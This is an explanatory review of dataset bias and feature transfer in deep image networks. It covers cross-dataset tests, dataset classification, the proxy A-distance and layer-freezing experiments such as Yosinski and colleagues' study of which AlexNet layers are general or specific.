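# Dataset bias and feature transfer in deep networks: which layers carry over to new data and which must be adapted

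## What dataset bias and feature transfer are

Dataset bias consists of patterns in a dataset that come from how it was collected and do not hold in other data for the same task. A model trained on the dataset learns these patterns along with the useful ones, so its accuracy drops on data from elsewhere. Features are the numbers a neural network computes from an input on the way to its answer, and feature transfer is the reuse of learned features for new data or a new task. A central practical question in both subjects is which layers of a trained network can stay as they are when it is used on new data, and which have to change.

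Saenko, Kulis and colleagues (2010) give an early example of dataset bias in *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains*. They collected photographs of 31 kinds of office object, such as staplers, mugs and desk lamps. The pictures came from Amazon's product pages, a digital SLR camera in an office, and a webcam. Their baseline classifier stored 20 labelled Amazon pictures of each kind and gave every new picture the label of the stored picture most like it. It labelled 33% of other Amazon pictures correctly but only 3% of webcam pictures, which is about the rate expected from random guessing. With only three labelled webcam pictures of each kind to compare against, the same classifier got 43% of webcam pictures right, so those pictures were not especially hard in themselves.

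The Amazon pictures have studio lighting and a standard viewpoint, and *Maximizing Information in Domain-Invariant Representation Improves Transfer Learning* (2023) notes that they have no background. The webcam pictures are small and noisy, with distorted colours and a real office behind the object.

Accuracy on this benchmark, now known as Office-31, has risen greatly since 2010, when the classifier compared counts of 800 hand-designed local patterns. In *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2015) reported 61.6% from Amazon to webcam for a deep network without adaptation. In *PAS* (2026), the average for adapted networks is 91.9% with ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and 97.9% with DeiT-Base, a vision transformer. Accuracy in the opposite direction, from webcam to Amazon, is still lower, at 70.6% and 82.0% respectively.

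### Datasets, domains and bias

A dataset is a finite collection of examples, here mostly images with one label each. A domain is the distribution from which the examples come. Pan and Yang, in *A Survey on Transfer Learning*, define a domain as a pair {𝒳, P(X)}, the space of possible inputs and a probability distribution over it, and a task as a pair {𝒴, P(Y|X)}, the set of labels and the probability of each label given an input. The source is the domain or task the network is trained on, and the target is the one it is meant to be used on. Distribution shift is any difference between the source and target distributions. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the training distribution and out-of-distribution otherwise. The Amazon and webcam pictures have the same possible inputs and the same 31 labels but differ in P(X).

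The word "bias" implies a standard that a dataset falls short of, whereas "shift" is neutral about which of two domains is the right one. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) applied such a standard to the image collections of their day. They saw all of them as attempts to sample the same visual world, so it made sense to ask how well each one did. They granted that the standard depends on the observer and the task.

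Dataset bias has several suspected causes. Selection bias arises when a collection favours certain scenes, such as streets over countryside. Capture bias arises because photographers tend to frame an object in similar ways. The cars in one collection, Caltech-101, mostly appear from the side, while those in ImageNet, a much larger collection, are often racing cars. Label bias arises when annotators use different names for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn". Negative set bias comes from the pictures that don't contain the object. A car detector also learns from pictures without cars, but a collection can include only a small fraction of everything that is not a car. If that fraction is unrepresentative, the detector becomes overconfident about things it never had to reject in training.

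Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, connected these causes to the two distributions above. Capture bias is mainly a difference in P(X), and a feature that encodes the category and ignores how the photograph was taken could in principle remove it. Label bias and negative set bias affect the relation between images and labels. No feature can reconcile two collections whose annotators distinguished "grass" from "lawn" differently.

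*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) separates bias among datasets, which concerns how well a collection covers the concepts and content of the real world, from social and stereotypical bias. A collection with too many racing cars is biased only in the first sense. Demographic bias, as the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) uses the term, means that a model behaves differently for groups of people who differ in an attribute such as gender, race or age. The two kinds of bias can still share a cause. In the survey's example, owners and makers of expensive cars like to post pictures of them in front of landmarks or beautiful scenery. A network trained on such pictures could come to treat scenery as evidence of an expensive car. This would be a spurious correlation, meaning a link between a label and an irrelevant attribute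 that holds only in the training data.

### Layers and features

Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues won the 2012 ImageNet competition with AlexNet, which is small enough to serve as a running example. The competition's training set has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. AlexNet has eight layers with trainable weights, five convolutional (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected (fc6 to fc8).

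A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. In a fully connected layer every output depends on every input. For fc6 the computation is

h₆ = f(W₆h₅ + b₆),

where h₅ is the list of numbers coming out of conv5, W₆ is a matrix of weights, b₆ is a list of offsets, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, h₆, is the network's fc6 feature for that image, a list of 4,096 numbers. The next layer, fc7, turns it into another 4,096. Finally fc8 produces 1,000 scores, one for each class, and a function named softmax converts them to probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials.

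Features near the input are less specific to a dataset than features near the output. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) point out in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that networks trained on natural images nearly always learn similar first-layer filters, which respond to edges at particular angles or to blobs of colour. This happens so reliably across datasets and training objectives that practitioners suspect a software bug when they see anything else. In the last layer, fc8, each output stands for one class of one dataset.

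Later experiments mostly use two newer designs, residual networks (ResNets) and vision transformers (ViTs). A ResNet adds the input of each small group of layers to that group's output, which makes it possible to train much deeper networks. Researchers usually treat ResNet-50 as four large blocks and a final layer. A ViT cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of blocks that can update each patch's list using information from all the others.

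### Reusing a trained network

Pretraining means training a network on a large source dataset, then starting the target network from the resulting weights. It helps most when target data are scarce. Plested and Gedeon (2022), in *Deep transfer learning for image classification*, mention medical imaging tasks with only hundreds of labelled examples, for which researchers start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They also describe negative transfer, in which pretraining on a poorly related source makes the target network perform worse than it would without pretraining.

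The usual method, as Yosinski and colleagues describe it, is to copy the first n layers of the pretrained network into a new one, give the remaining layers random weights, and train on the target data. The copied layers can be frozen (their weights stay fixed) or fine-tuned (their weights keep changing during training). Fine-tuning many weights on few target examples risks overfitting, or fitting accidents of the small sample, so people often freeze the copied layers when they have little target data and fine-tune them when they have more.

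Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, put these choices in one notation. The network is f = fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₁, where layer 1 acts first and θᵢ denotes the weights of layer i. For a chosen set of layers S, fine-tuning minimises the error on the labelled target data by changing only those θᵢ with i in S, while every other layer keeps its pretrained value. Full fine-tuning is S = {1, …, n}, and training only the last layer is S = {n}. S can also be {1}, which retrains only the first layer, though the usual recipe leaves that option out. The argument for a small S is that some pretrained layers may already be close to the best values for the target, and training them further on a handful of examples can easily make them worse.

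The head is the last layer, fc8 in AlexNet, which turns features into predictions. A linear probe is a new linear classifier trained on frozen features to find out what they contain. If a probe on the fc7 features separates mugs from staplers well, those features contain the information needed to tell them apart in a form a linear classifier can use.

Training a probe on labelled new data is a different test from running the old head on that data, and the two can give different results. A network may do badly on webcam pictures with its old head, while a probe trained on labelled webcam pictures does well using the same features. In that case the features carried over, but the old head's mapping from features to labels did not.

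### Three kinds of shift

How much of a network has to change plausibly depends on what changed in the data. Lee and colleagues sort shifts into three kinds.

- **Input-level shift.** The images look different and their content stays the same. Their example is CIFAR-10-C, a version of the small-photo dataset CIFAR-10 with blur, noise and similar corruptions. Camelyon17, a set of medical images from several hospitals, comes close to this kind because lighting varies between hospitals.
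- **Feature-level shift.** The classes keep their names and their members change. In a dataset called Entity-30, the class "vegetables" contains some vegetables in the source and other vegetables in the target.
- **Output-level shift.** The link from features to labels changes. In CIFAR-Flip the images are the original ones and every label y becomes 9 − y. A more natural case is CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour goes together with gender in the source data. The target data balance the groups, so a network that used gender as a clue to hair colour loses the clue.

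In Pan and Yang's terms, the first two kinds of shift change P(X), and CIFAR-Flip changes only P(Y|X). Real shifts often mix these kinds. Between the Amazon and webcam images, the camera, lighting and background change, and so do the particular mugs and staplers, so the shift is partly input-level and partly feature-level.

This sorting assumes that each kind of shift alters only one aspect of the data, so only the part of the network that handles that aspect should need to change. This is hard to check because blurring an image, for example, alters the output of every layer. A difference between the fc7 features of blurred and sharp images does not by itself show that fc7 is the layer to change, since adapting conv1 might correct those features without changing fc7's weights.

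### Two versions of the transfer question

Yosinski and colleagues call features learned on task A general to the extent that they also work for another task B, and specific to A to the extent that they don't. Whether a layer is general therefore always depends on the pair of tasks. The first layer's edge detectors seem to be useful for almost any image task, while the output layer, fc8, works for only one list of classes, so features must change from general to specific somewhere in between.

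Where that happens may depend on which of two problems one is solving, which Pan and Yang call inductive and transductive transfer. In inductive transfer, the task changes and labelled target data are available. Yosinski and colleagues studied this problem when they split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves and reused layers from one half on the other. In transductive transfer, commonly called unsupervised domain adaptation, the task stays the same, but the domain changes and the target data have no labels. An example is moving from labelled Amazon pictures to unlabelled webcam pictures of the same 31 categories.

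A result about layers in the first problem does not automatically apply to the second, for two reasons. First, new classes require a new head because fc8 has no outputs for classes absent from its training data, but the old head might still be usable when the classes stay the same and only the domain changes. A layer that is specific to the task therefore need not be specific to the domain. Second, in the first problem, researchers can use target labels to retrain the layers above the reused ones, and those layers can learn to make good use of slightly unsuitable features. The second problem has no target labels, so the same features may reduce accuracy more.

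Long and colleagues were aware of the difference. The layer-by-layer results of Yosinski and colleagues motivated them to adapt AlexNet's fully connected layers, but they noted that the earlier method needs enough labelled target examples and so does not apply directly to domain adaptation. Many practical cases lie between the two problems, with the same task, a new domain and a few target labels. Lee and colleagues work in that setting.

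A single experiment can also contain both transfers in sequence. The 61.6% that Long and colleagues reported from Amazon to webcam came from an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet. They first moved it from 1,000 ImageNet classes to the 31 office categories, using labelled Amazon pictures and a new fc8, and then tested it on webcam pictures without any webcam labels. Either step could have introduced errors. With labelled SLR pictures as the source, the same procedure reached 95.4% on the webcam, even though the SLR set is about a sixth of the size of the Amazon set. That suggests the change of domain was the main source of error. However, the SLR and webcam pictures show the same physical objects, which makes the move from SLR to webcam much easier than the one from Amazon.

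## How dataset bias is measured

Torralba and Efros measured dataset bias by comparing datasets with each other. They ruled out the more direct comparison with the real visual world because any sample of it is itself a dataset and could have its own biases. Researchers still rely on their two tests. The cross-dataset test trains a model on one dataset and tests it on others. Dataset classification, which they called "Name That Dataset", trains a classifier to tell which dataset an image came from. The cross-dataset test measures lost performance directly, but it needs datasets that share some labels. Dataset classification works on any collections, but its link to lost performance is less certain.

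### Training on one dataset and testing on another

For each of six datasets, Torralba and Efros trained a classifier on 500 pictures with cars and 2,000 without. They then used each classifier to rank 1,050 new pictures from every one of the six datasets, 50 of which had cars. They scored each ranking by average precision (AP), which is 100 when every car picture ranks above all the others and about 5 for a random ranking.

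| Trained on | AP on the same dataset | Mean AP on the other five | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 30% |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28% |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 | 7% |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 40% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 73% |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 61% |
| Mean | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |

The percentage drop also depends on how hard the other datasets are. A "person" classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and 33.9 on average elsewhere. That average was high only because people were easy to recognise in Caltech-101 (76.7) and MSRC (61.0), not because the classifier generalised well. On the remaining three datasets it scored below 12.

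Part of the loss came from the pictures without cars. Torralba and Efros tested each car detector on cars from its own dataset but drew the pictures without cars from all six datasets. The average precision of the detector trained on SUN09 fell from 67.6 to 53.8, and the detectors trained on LabelMe and PASCAL VOC lost 18% and 16%. The detector trained on ImageNet lost nothing, probably because ImageNet has a large variety of pictures without cars.

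Torralba and Efros also measured how much a training example from one dataset is worth when the detector is tested on another. For detecting cars in PASCAL VOC, one LabelMe example was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL VOC example. They estimated that modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL VOC examples would take ten times as much PASCAL VOC data, or about 50,000 LabelMe examples. For every pair of different datasets, an example from the other dataset was worth less than one from the dataset used for testing.

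### Naming the dataset

For dataset classification, Torralba and Efros drew 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets. They described every image with hand-designed features, such as a thumbnail or counts of local patterns, and trained a linear classifier to choose among the 12. The best classifier identified the right dataset for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing. Accuracy was still rising when they had used all their training images.

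Selection bias explains part of the classifier's ability to tell datasets apart. But even on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, which hold the subject constant, the classifier named the right dataset 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

### The same tests on network features

Early work with AlexNet suggested that features learned from ImageNet might remove dataset bias, at least between some of the domains in Office-31. Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues tested this in *One-Shot Adaptation of Supervised Deep Convolutional Models* (2013), using the 16 office categories that also appear in ImageNet. They froze an AlexNet trained on all of ImageNet and trained linear classifiers on its fc7 features. A classifier trained on about 20,000 labelled ImageNet pictures had an accuracy of 74.5% on ImageNet pictures and 59.2% on webcam pictures. One trained on 20 Amazon pictures per category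 had an accuracy of 80.2% on Amazon pictures and 54.1% on webcam pictures. Training on ImageNet gave better results on webcam pictures, but the bias remained, since both classifiers were less accurate on webcam pictures than on pictures from their own source.

A classifier trained on one webcam picture per category, 16 in all, reached 65.0% and beat the one trained on 20,000 ImageNet pictures. With features from layer fc8, however, the ImageNet classifier was slightly ahead, at 66.2% against 63.1%.

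Tommasi and colleagues repeated both of the 2011 tests on AlexNet features. These features made it easier to tell 12 datasets apart than hand-designed features did. For the cross-dataset test, they used 40 classes that several collections share. A classifier trained on Caltech-256 with hand-designed features recognised 25.2% of Caltech-256 images, 15.1% of ImageNet images and 9.4% of images from SUN, a collection of scenes. With AlexNet's fc7 features, the figures were 73.2%, 56.1% and 20.2%.

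Whether the bias shrank depends on how one measures it. The percentage drop fell from 51.5% to 47.9%, but the gap between the classifier's own dataset and the others grew from 13 points to 35. Tommasi and colleagues preferred the gap in points, because a 75% drop from a score of 100 matters more than a 75% drop from 25. Their measure is

CD = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Self − Others)/100)),

where Self is the score on the training dataset and Others the mean score elsewhere. CD is 0.5 when there is no gap and cannot exceed 0.73, the value for a gap of 100 points. Here it rose from 0.53 to 0.58. By this measure, better features made the bias worse, even though accuracy improved on every dataset.

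### Dataset classification at web scale

The datasets in these early tests were small, and several came from laboratories. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, asked whether much larger and more varied datasets were still easy to tell apart. Their main test used YFCC (photos uploaded to Flickr), CC (captioned images from the web) and DataComp (captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages). They trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network with 27 million weights, to classify images by dataset, using a million images from each. On 10,000 other images from each dataset, its accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

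Adding WIT (images from Wikipedia), LAION and ImageNet makes six datasets, which give 20 possible combinations of three. Accuracy was above 62% in all 20 and above 80% in 16. The other four are the combinations that include both DataComp and LAION, which both come from Common Crawl and went through similar filtering. With all six datasets at once, accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

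Even a ConvNeXt with 7,000 weights reached 72.4% accuracy on this task with YFCC, CC and DataComp. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked.

A network with millions of weights can memorise which training image belongs to which dataset, so Liu and He ran a control. They drew three "pseudo-datasets" at random from YFCC, so the sets had no real differences. With up to 10,000 images per set, the network memorised the labels and reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it stayed at about 33%, or chance, on new ones. With 100,000 images per set, training failed. On the real datasets, more training images improved accuracy on new images. These results rule out memorisation as the explanation for that accuracy, as well as a flaw in the procedure that would make any three sets of images look different.

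Liu and He also tested whether a network has to train on dataset labels to learn features that separate the datasets. They froze a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns without labels by filling in hidden parts of images, and trained only a linear probe to identify the dataset. The probe reached 78.4% accuracy when the MAE had trained on the same three datasets and 76.2% when it had trained only on ImageNet. A network of the same design trained from start to finish on dataset labels reached 82.9%. General-purpose features thus already contain information about an image's source. These results don't establish what kind of information this is, because an MAE's features may encode image quality as well as content.

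### What the classifier picks up

Liu and He suspected that the network might be using low-level traces such as JPEG compression. They trained and tested it on images with altered colours, noise or blur, and its accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. They concluded that the network used more than low-level traces.

To separate the possible cues, Zeng and colleagues transformed images from YFCC, CC and DataComp so that each version kept only one kind of information, and trained a new classifier on each version. A classifier trained on the original images, with a shorter training run than Liu and He's, reached 82.0% accuracy.

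| What the transformed images keep | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| A reconstruction from a compressed code | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 71.0% to 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only (low frequencies) | 70.4% |
| The object class at each pixel | 69.8% |
| A written caption | 63.8% to 66.1% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
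| All pixels, in random order | 52.2% |
| One average colour per image | 48.5% |

The results fit visible differences in content. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, and its images are darker on average. DataComp has many products and digital graphics on plain backgrounds. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the meaning and structure of the images are major parts of the bias. However, accuracy stayed close to 82% when they cut images into 16-pixel squares and shuffled the squares, so the classifier could do nearly as well with only small local patterns.

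In April 2026, Saleknia and Sabokrou proposed in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that these local patterns come largely from image size. DataComp has many images around 100 pixels across, while CC has many around 640. Networks need inputs of a fixed size, usually 224 by 224 pixels, and shrinking or enlarging an image to that size leaves traces in its fine detail. Blur and colour changes do not reliably remove these traces.

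They tested the idea in three ways. First, they generated textures that showed nothing and gave them to networks trained on the three datasets. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the 100-pixel textures to DataComp, and 49% to 57% of the 640-pixel textures to CC. Next, they shrank real images to 112 pixels before enlarging them to 224, which hides some of the traces. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. Finally, they shrank each image, enlarged it again, subtracted the result from the original, and trained networks on the difference alone. Accuracy was 88% to 89%, higher than on the original images.

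The texture experiment shows convincingly that the networks use image size. The other two experiments are harder to interpret, because shrinking an image to 112 pixels also destroys real detail, and the difference images still contain the outlines of objects. Outlines alone gave Zeng and colleagues more than 70% accuracy.

To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou used features from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on 142 million unlabeled images. They grouped the images into three clusters by feature similarity and checked how well the clusters matched the three datasets. The best match was 47%, whereas a linear probe on the same features identified the dataset with 66.9% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the same clustering method matched the classes with 82% accuracy, so it can find groups when they are distinct.

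Clustering probably underestimates how much the datasets differ in content. It splits images along their largest differences, such as indoor versus outdoor, and a dataset can have consistent features that appear on both sides of such a split. Captions are better evidence of differences in content. A sentence such as "a white mug on a plain background" can carry few traces of resizing, and captions alone identified the dataset about twice as often as guessing would. The web-scale datasets do differ in content, but less than the 84.7% figure suggests.

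In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) took 100,000 chest X-rays from each of four public collections and converted them to the same file format, compression and size. They cropped the images to the lungs and covered the top corners, where machines often leave markings. A ResNet-50 still identified the source collection of 99.28% of the images, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 98.96% using only heart and lung tissue, and 86.6% using maps of the organs' shapes, so much of the signal seems to lie in brightness and texture. They did not test whether a diagnostic model trained on one collection would fail on another.

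### The proxy A-distance

For a pair of domains, researchers often turn the accuracy of such a classifier into a distance. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe the procedure, which Ben-David and colleagues proposed in 2006. Take samples of equal size from the source and the target, and label the source examples 0 and the target examples 1. Train a classifier on part of this mixture and measure its error e, the fraction it gets wrong, on the rest. The proxy A-distance is then

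d = 2(1 − 2e).

A classifier that does no better than guessing has e = 0.5, so d = 0. An error of 0.1 gives d = 2(1 − 0.2) = 1.6. A perfect classifier has e = 0, so d = 2, the largest possible value.

The formula approximates a distance between the two distributions themselves. Suppose h is a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, and consider how often it outputs 1 in each domain. The distance is

2 · max |P_source(h(x) = 1) − P_target(h(x) = 1)|,

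where the maximum runs over all classifiers of a chosen kind, such as linear ones. If the best of them outputs 1 for 90% of target examples and 10% of source examples, the distance is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. That classifier is wrong on 10% of each domain, so e = 0.1, and the first formula also gives 1.6. Finding the best classifier exactly is usually hard, and the word "proxy" refers to using a trained one in its place. The distance is also one term in an upper bound on target error.

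Two proxy A-distances are comparable only if they were measured with the same kind of classifier and features, because the value depends on both. For example, Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged DataComp images with a network that sharpens them, then tested how well different classifiers could tell the enlarged copies from the originals. Both sets contained the same pictures. A fine-tuned DINOv2 got 95.4% right, which corresponds to a distance of 1.81. A linear probe on frozen DINOv2 features got 76.6%, or 1.06, and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same frozen features got 65.3%, or 0.61.

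### When a detectable difference does harm

If a classifier can distinguish between two datasets, their images differ in some way. A model trained on one dataset performs worse on the other only if it depends on those differences.

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) examined the mistakes that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet made on images in other styles. The network often labelled clip art and paintings "comic book", infographics "website" and sketches "envelope". All three labels are ImageNet classes, so the network was classifying the style of the image instead of the object in it. Ordinary photographs did not produce this pattern.

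Tommasi and colleagues found two datasets between which some object classifiers transfer well and others poorly. ETH80 contains pictures of toys and MSRCORID contains pictures of real objects, and their dataset classifier almost never confused the two. Yet a car classifier trained on fc7 features from the toys scored an AP of 90.9 on the real cars, and one trained on the real cars scored 93.8 on the toys. For cows, the corresponding scores were 5.3 and 10.4, although both cow classifiers scored at least 90 on their own dataset. One possible reason is that AlexNet's 1,000 training classes included cars but not cows. The choice of negative test pictures also affected the scores. When Tommasi and colleagues took the test pictures without cows from the training dataset, the AP from real cows to toy cows rose from 10.4 to 47.4, but the AP from toy cows to real cows rose only from 5.3 to 11.0.

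The effect of changing datasets also depends on what the model is trained to do. Liu and He trained networks on each of their six datasets with two methods that need no labels, and measured the loss on all six. One method was contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match altered copies of the same image. The other was a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to fill in missing parts of an image. On LAION images, the contrastive network trained on YFCC had a loss of 2.764, 55% higher than the 1.779 of the one trained on LAION. The corresponding MAE losses were 0.332 and 0.314, a difference of 6%. The two datasets were equally easy to tell apart in both cases. Losses from different methods are not on a common scale, so the percentages are only a rough comparison, but this change of dataset appears to affect the MAE much less.

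The proxy A-distance can also understate how badly a model will do on new data. CIFAR-Flip changes every label but none of the images, so a classifier that sees only the images can do no better than guess which version they came from, and the distance is 0. A model that was perfect on the original labels would get every answer wrong on the new ones.

A better representation also doesn't always bring the domains closer together. *Semi-supervised representation learning via dual autoencoders for domain adaptation* (2019) measured the proxy A-distance before and after learning features that worked well for transfer. The distance rose on a set of spam emails and fell on Reuters news articles. On a set of newsgroup posts and a set of object photographs, it rose for some pairs of domains and fell for others. A plausible explanation is that features that make the classes easier to separate can also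 make the domains easier to separate, as happened when Tommasi and colleagues replaced hand-designed features with AlexNet's.

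## The layer-freezing experiment that separated general from specific layers

The cross-dataset test can show that a network has learned something peculiar to its source dataset, but not in which layer. In 2014 Yosinski and colleagues copied the first n layers of a trained AlexNet, froze them, and trained new layers on top for a different task. They measured how much accuracy fell for each value of n. Their results are the best-known evidence that early layers are general and late layers specific. They also found a second cause of lost accuracy, which appears even when the task stays the same.

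### The networks

Yosinski and colleagues randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two groups of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 training images each. They trained one AlexNet from scratch on each group, called baseA and baseB. A base network correctly labelled 62.5% of new images from its own group. The same design reached 57.5% on all 1,000 classes, where there were more wrong labels to choose from.

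Next they chose a layer n between 1 and 7 and built four kinds of network to classify the images of group B.

| Network | Source of layers 1 to n | What happens to those layers |
|---|---|---|
| BnB | baseB | They stay frozen |
| AnB | baseA | They stay frozen |
| BnB+ | baseB | They keep training on B |
| AnB+ | baseA | They keep training on B |

In all four, the layers above n start from random weights and train on B. For n = 3, the network A3B has frozen copies of baseA's conv1, conv2 and conv3, and five new layers that learn to classify B's images from conv3's output. If A3B does as well as baseB, then baseA's third-layer features are general with respect to B. The series stops at n = 7 because new classes need a new fc8.

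Training one network took about 9.5 days on a GPU, so Yosinski and colleagues trained only eight base networks, from four random splits of the classes, and few networks for each value of n.

### Two reasons for losing accuracy

BnB looks pointless at first. It takes layers that already work on B, freezes them, and trains the rest on B again. But AnB can do worse than baseB for two reasons. The features from A may not suit B, or cutting a network in two and retraining only the upper part may do damage by itself. BnB is subject only to the second problem, so it can serve as a control:

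acc(baseB) − acc(AnB) = [acc(baseB) − acc(BnB)] + [acc(BnB) − acc(AnB)].

The first bracket is the damage from the cut, and the second is the specificity of the features.

BnB matched baseB with one or two frozen layers. It did worse with three to six, with the largest drop in performance at layers 4 and 5, and was nearly back to the base level at layer 7. Yosinski and colleagues attributed the drop in the middle to fragile co-adaptation. Neighbouring layers that train together come to depend on each other in complicated ways, and the upper layers can't relearn their part when the lower ones are fixed. A good solution exists, because baseB's original upper layers would fit the frozen ones, but gradient descent found it only when all the layers trained together. Near the top of the network, there are only one or two layers to relearn, which seems to be easy enough.

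AnB also matched baseB at layers 1 and 2, so both layers are general here. Accuracy dropped slightly at layer 3 and more at layers 4 to 7. Yosinski and colleagues published the layer-by-layer accuracies only as a graph, but they reported that most of the loss comes from lost co-adaptation at layers 3 to 5 and from specificity at layers 6 and 7. With seven layers frozen, AnB was about 8 percentage points below baseB. Nearly all of that gap is due to specificity, because BnB had almost recovered.

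Comparing AnB with BnB suggests that features become specific to their task mostly in the fully connected layers. AnB alone would suggest that this happens around layer 4. Subtracting BnB's accuracy drop from AnB's assumes that cutting the network lowers accuracy equally in both, which nobody can check directly. For example, the upper layers of A4B have to learn a new solution, and baseA's fourth layer might make this easier or harder than baseB's does.

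### Less similar tasks and random filters

The two random halves of ImageNet are very similar. ImageNet has 13 classes of cat, from tabby to cheetah, and a random split puts six or seven of them in each half, so features for telling cats apart are useful in both.

To get two tasks that differ more, Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet's classes into man-made and natural things. WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings that the classes belong to, lists 522 of them as artefacts and 410 as organisms. The researchers sorted the other 68 by hand, putting pizza and bagels in the man-made group and bananas and volcanoes in the natural group. This gave 551 man-made classes and 449 natural ones.

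The loss from frozen features now grew faster with n, reaching 25 points at layer 7, compared with 8 for the random split. They compared only base and transfer networks on this split, so without BnB results we can't tell how much of the 25 points is due to the cut. The cut probably accounts for little of it, because it did almost no harm at layer 7 in the random split.

For a lower bound, Yosinski and colleagues also froze n layers of random weights and trained the rest. Accuracy fell quickly with one and two random layers and was near chance with three or more. The network with three random layers failed to converge, and they thought other settings might have let it train much better. Features transferred from the dissimilar task performed better than random ones. An earlier study by Jarrett and colleagues had found random filters almost as good as learned ones, but in networks of two or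 three layers and on Caltech-101, a much smaller dataset. Yosinski and colleagues suspected that the fully trained networks in that study had overfitted, which would make the random filters look better than they were.

### When the copied layers keep training

Fine-tuning the copied layers removed the drop in performance. BnB+ performed about as well as baseB at every n, so the layers could restore their co-adaptation when all of them were trained.

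AnB+ beat baseB by an average of 1.6 points over all values of n, and by 2.1 points when at least five layers came from baseA. Longer training can't explain this, because BnB+ trained for just as long and AnB+ beat it by 1.4 and 1.7 points on the same two averages. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the effect of having seen group A lasts through 450,000 further training steps. AnB+ had learned from about twice as many images as baseB, which probably helped even though half of them showed other classes.

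Keeping more layers made the gain slightly larger. According to Plested and Gedeon, this finding has strongly influenced how people set up transfer learning, and the usual recipe is to keep everything except the head. Later experiments support the recipe less clearly. In *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification*, Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021) moved Inception v4, a much deeper convolutional network, from ImageNet to four small datasets. They gave random weights to the head alone or to the head and one or two of the blocks below it, then fine-tuned the whole network. For each case they searched for the best learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step.

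| Target data | New head only | Head and one block | Head and two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 (everyday objects) | 83.7% | 84.3% | 83.6% |
| Describable Textures | 77.3% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 94.6% | 94.6% | 94.5% |
| Aircraft (aircraft models) | 93.8% | 93.6% | 93.0% |

Discarding a block helped on the first two datasets and made no clear difference on the others. For the first two, the best learning rates were about ten times lower when only the head was new than when a block was replaced as well. Plested and colleagues suggest that a low rate preserves the useful lower layers but also keeps the upper layers too close to their ImageNet values, and that reinitialising the upper layers lets them specialise. The gains are small, but a specific layer can evidently be a worse starting point than random weights.

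### A change of task within one domain

Yosinski and colleagues used one architecture and one dataset, and their comparison of man-made and natural classes showed how much the result depends on the pair of tasks. The boundary between layers 5 and 6 is therefore a finding about AlexNet and these tasks. It may be related to AlexNet's design, which changes from convolutional to fully connected layers at that point.

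The experiment is also limited as a test of dataset bias because both halves come from ImageNet. The pictures came from the same collection process and have the same typical framing and quality, and only the classes differ. If some filters in conv2 worked only on sharp, well-lit photographs, they would serve A and B equally well, so the experiment would count them as general, although they might be useless on webcam pictures. The experiment can detect features tied to a set of classes, but it can detect almost none that are tied to a way of taking photographs. Long and colleagues, whose adaptation method starts from this result, had to assume that the upper layers are also the ones most affected by a change of domain.

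### The same protocol in other fields

Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, applied the protocol to a problem in which the task changes but the inputs stay the same. Their networks had four hidden layers. They took the coordinates of a point in a square 2 units wide with grounded edges, and returned the electric potential that a small charge inside the square produces at that point, which is given by Poisson's equation. Moving the charge creates a new task. Magill, Qureshi and de Haan trained networks with the charge at the centre, froze the first n layers, and retrained the rest with the charge 0.6 units to the side.

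For each layer, Magill and colleagues divided the loss of the frozen transfer network by that of the frozen control, so a perfectly general layer has a ratio of 1. The ratio was about 5 for the first two layers, which was within measurement error of 1, and about 100,000 for the fourth. The third layer's ratio depended on the network's width, falling from about 64 with 8 neurons per layer to 18 with 16. They saw possible signs of co-adaptation only in the narrowest networks, and continuing to train the transferred layers brought no extra gain. Inside one network, the first layer's outputs describe a point's position by its coordinates and its distance from the walls, corners and centre. This information is useful wherever the charge is, which may explain why the first layer is general.

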